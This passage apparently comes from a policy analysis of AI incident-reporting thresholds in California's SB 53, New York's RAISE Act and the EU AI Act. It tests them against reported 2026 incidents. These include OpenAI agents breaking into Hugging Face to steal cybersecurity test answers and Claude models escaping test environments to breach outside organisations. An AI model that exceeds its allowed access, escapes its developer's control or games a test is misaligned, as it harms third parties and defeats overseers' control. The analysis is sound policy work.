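- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no harm, so it can cover a near miss. It doesn't apply if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same two definitions. New York and California had both considered higher casualty thresholds. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people. The amended New York bill, as published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to DWT's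 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

### One death, or an irreversible blackout

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for what it calls a "serious incident". A single death is enough, as is serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Of the three laws, only the AI Act mentions irreversibility in its definition of an incident.

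According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents. Infrastructure has a shorter deadline than death, although death is the least reversible item on the list. This order makes more sense if quick reports are meant to limit further harm, because a failed power grid may endanger more people every hour. Read literally, though, the definition leaves out a blackout that engineers can repair, even a long one, unless it also causes one of the other harms.

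These deadlines belong to the rules for high-risk systems, such as those companies use in infrastructure or hiring. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the required detail depends on how severe the incident is. Developers must also report patterns that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses.

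Europe's code of practice for these models deals with permanence more directly. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, when developers list the risks a model could create, they have to consider whether the damage would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". They also have to consider whether harm could happen faster than anyone could respond. But the code leaves open how much extra weight a permanent loss should get.

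### Whether a low threshold hides larger accidents

California's threshold of about 50 deaths is a minimum that also covers an accident that kills everyone, so it doesn't imply that legislators thought an AI accident could kill only about 50 people. If developers had to report only accidents that killed a million people, the government would learn nothing from smaller ones and might hear about the first large one too late. The legislators also wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to the expected-loss rule.

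But SB 53 has no higher category. Suppose one developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will contribute to 60 deaths, and another estimates the same chance that its model will kill eight billion people. The expected deaths are 0.06 and eight million, but both risks count as catastrophic, and both developers would have to send the state the same kind of summary. The term "material risk" might allow an official to take a smaller probability seriously when the possible toll is larger, as Price recommends, but nothing in the definition requires this.

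The reporting forms have a similar gap. By law, California's Office of Emergency Services must collect the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office does not have to ask how bad the incident could have been or whether anyone can undo it. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined incident information. If it publishes only a count, readers will have the same difficulty as users of the AI Incident Database.

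Developers can fill much of this gap themselves. SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and lets them set several levels of danger in it. A developer could use one level for a model that might cause an industrial-scale accident and another for a model that might end civilisation, but the law doesn't require them to distinguish the two.

A more serious problem is that most of the definitions depend on harm that has already happened. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would still leave out near misses, which kill nobody but would be the best warning of an irreversible accident. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for doing so with AI.

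### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions on its own. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part in the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to break into another company.

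Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Victims and other outsiders often notice such failures first. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors detected the rest. Relying on victims to notice failures is tolerable when they can close the breach and complain, but it would not work in an accident that left no victim able to do either.

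Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their testing environments and into the systems of three outside organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the breaches went back to April and that a malicious software package had run on 15 systems. Meta disclosed a similar case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

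Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from these incidents. People can repair most of the damage from a breach by rebuilding servers, deleting malicious software and changing passwords. But they can't make copied information secret again, so a breach may leave a small permanent loss. The harm was minor compared with the industrial accidents at Texas City or Bhopal. The incidents frightened people because nobody at the companies had meant them to happen and the next one might be worse.

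### Which definitions the incidents met

The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by AI that had escaped its developer's control. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists both cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the things a model might do. The event was therefore close in type to what the legislators had in mind and fell short of the definition only in size.

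| Definition | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: harm or near harm | Met | Met |
| California: critical safety incident | Not met, according to a state official | Not met, according to The Next Web |
| New York: critical safety incident | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| European Union: serious incident | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries for the AI Incident Database follow from its definition, which any real breach would satisfy. The European entries are uncertain because they depend on facts such as whether the intruders exposed personal data, and on whether a breach of a company's servers counts as serious harm to property.

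Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Legal researchers at LawAI think it is "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. The doubt presumably concerns the last item on California's list, since it is the only one that requires neither injury nor catastrophic harm. An official would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether the event showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

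That last question calls for a judgement about possible damage rather than actual damage. A regulator could call the attack a critical safety incident if they thought it showed that such agents might one day shut down hospitals, or decide it was not one if they thought it showed only that one company had a poorly secured test. New York's shorter deadline would not have changed this, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer decides that an incident qualifies or has good reason to believe it does. DWT advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a "technical bug" from a critical safety incident, which the summer's breaches suggest may be hard.

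The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators published accounts of it. LawAI argues that governments shouldn't have to depend on such disclosures, since companies may be reluctant to report serious events and know far more about AI than officials do. It adds that evidence from real incidents could help settle disagreements about AI, including political ones.

### What the companies did

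The companies responded much more strongly than the cost of repairing servers alone would explain. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with outside tools, after another agent had contacted a chatbot outside its training environment. These pauses did nothing for Hugging Face and make sense only as a way to prevent further, perhaps larger, accidents.

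OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public had never used the model, so there was no public harm to respond to. This is the clearest case of a company giving up something valuable because of possible damage. We can't infer how much damage OpenAI had in mind, since the embarrassment of another breach like the one at Hugging Face would have been reason enough to shelve the release.

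In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would improve the detection of near misses because it would cover conduct that could do harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But the conduct OpenAI describes is almost exactly what its own agents had just done. A company can reasonably begin with the failure it knows about, but the amendment might not cover an AI that manipulated its own developers or damaged equipment without taking any secrets.

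In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Evaluators can look for a dangerous capability before it hurts anyone, so this proposal also concerns possible damage. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed and promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

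### What governments did

After the attack, state politicians Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact, and called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their fear for "much of our digital infrastructure" if researchers can't reliably control their models. They were plainly concerned about possible damage, but they meant damage to infrastructure and services, not the end of humanity.

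Wiener had earlier sponsored a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks SB 53 should have covered the OpenAI hack. The official's answer at the August hearing confirms that it did not.

SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the definitions that excluded the summer's breaches. A review could therefore update which companies the law covers but leave those two definitions unchanged, unless the legislature changes them separately. *Trust but Verify*, a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International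 Peace published on 10 November 2026, describes California's implementation as important for AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The inquiry concerned damage already done, at least at first. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the large AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

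President Trump rejected new restrictions, and by mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligent AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These are meant to catch problems early, so the accord is also about future harm. But a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty, whether the resulting accident caused a million dollars in damage or killed a million people.

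The administration had opposed state regulation before any of the summer's incidents. DWT describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and thinks the laws of California and New York could be prime targets. Trump's position in September therefore did not depend only on how bad he judged the attack on Hugging Face to be.

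### Other reasons for the same decisions

The strong and weak responses are both hard to attribute to how people judged the possible harm. Liability could explain some of the caution. A company whose agents broke into another firm would be in a much worse position in court after a second break-in if it had changed nothing after the first. Fear of that could lead managers to pause training even if they never thought about anything larger than a lawsuit.

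The reporting laws themselves provide only a modest incentive. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million the first time a large developer violates the state's act, for example by failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later violations. The amount depends on the violation's severity, but the maximum is the same whether the incident injured one person or a million. The act leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so victims may also be able to sue under those laws.

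Competition can lead AI companies to support safety rules that bind everyone or to weaken their own commitments. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to want everyone to pause. An expert consulted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI's proposal for California might protect its lead by creating an obstacle for rivals, and might also reassure regulators and investors after the hack. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. The expert accepted that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe. A rule that benefits a large company can still be a good rule. KQED notes that the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly weakening their commitments. A developer could do that because it underrates the danger or because it expects competitors to go ahead anyway.

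The simplest explanation for opposition to new rules is probably that opponents doubt the danger. Someone who expects AI accidents to stay about as large as the attack on Hugging Face can treat that attack as a security failure for engineers to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that such failures give people a chance to improve their defences while the stakes are low. Trump's remarks would reflect impact neglect only if he hasn't considered how large a catastrophe might be. They don't show whether that is the case, or whether he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or that restrictions would do more harm.

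The summer's incidents are too few and too similar to tell these explanations apart. All were computer breaches with limited damage, involved a handful of companies, and became public within a few months of each other. OpenAI's decisions in September may have depended as much on the publicity as on what its agents had done. Incidents that companies kept private are also missing, and companies may have responded least to those.

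A better comparison would use two accidents that did the same damage, only one of which could easily have become a catastrophe. If companies and officials responded equally to both, they would be paying attention mainly to the damage done. We still couldn't learn from this how they weigh permanence, because shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a sensible precaution against both a costly but recoverable breach and an accident nobody could recover from.
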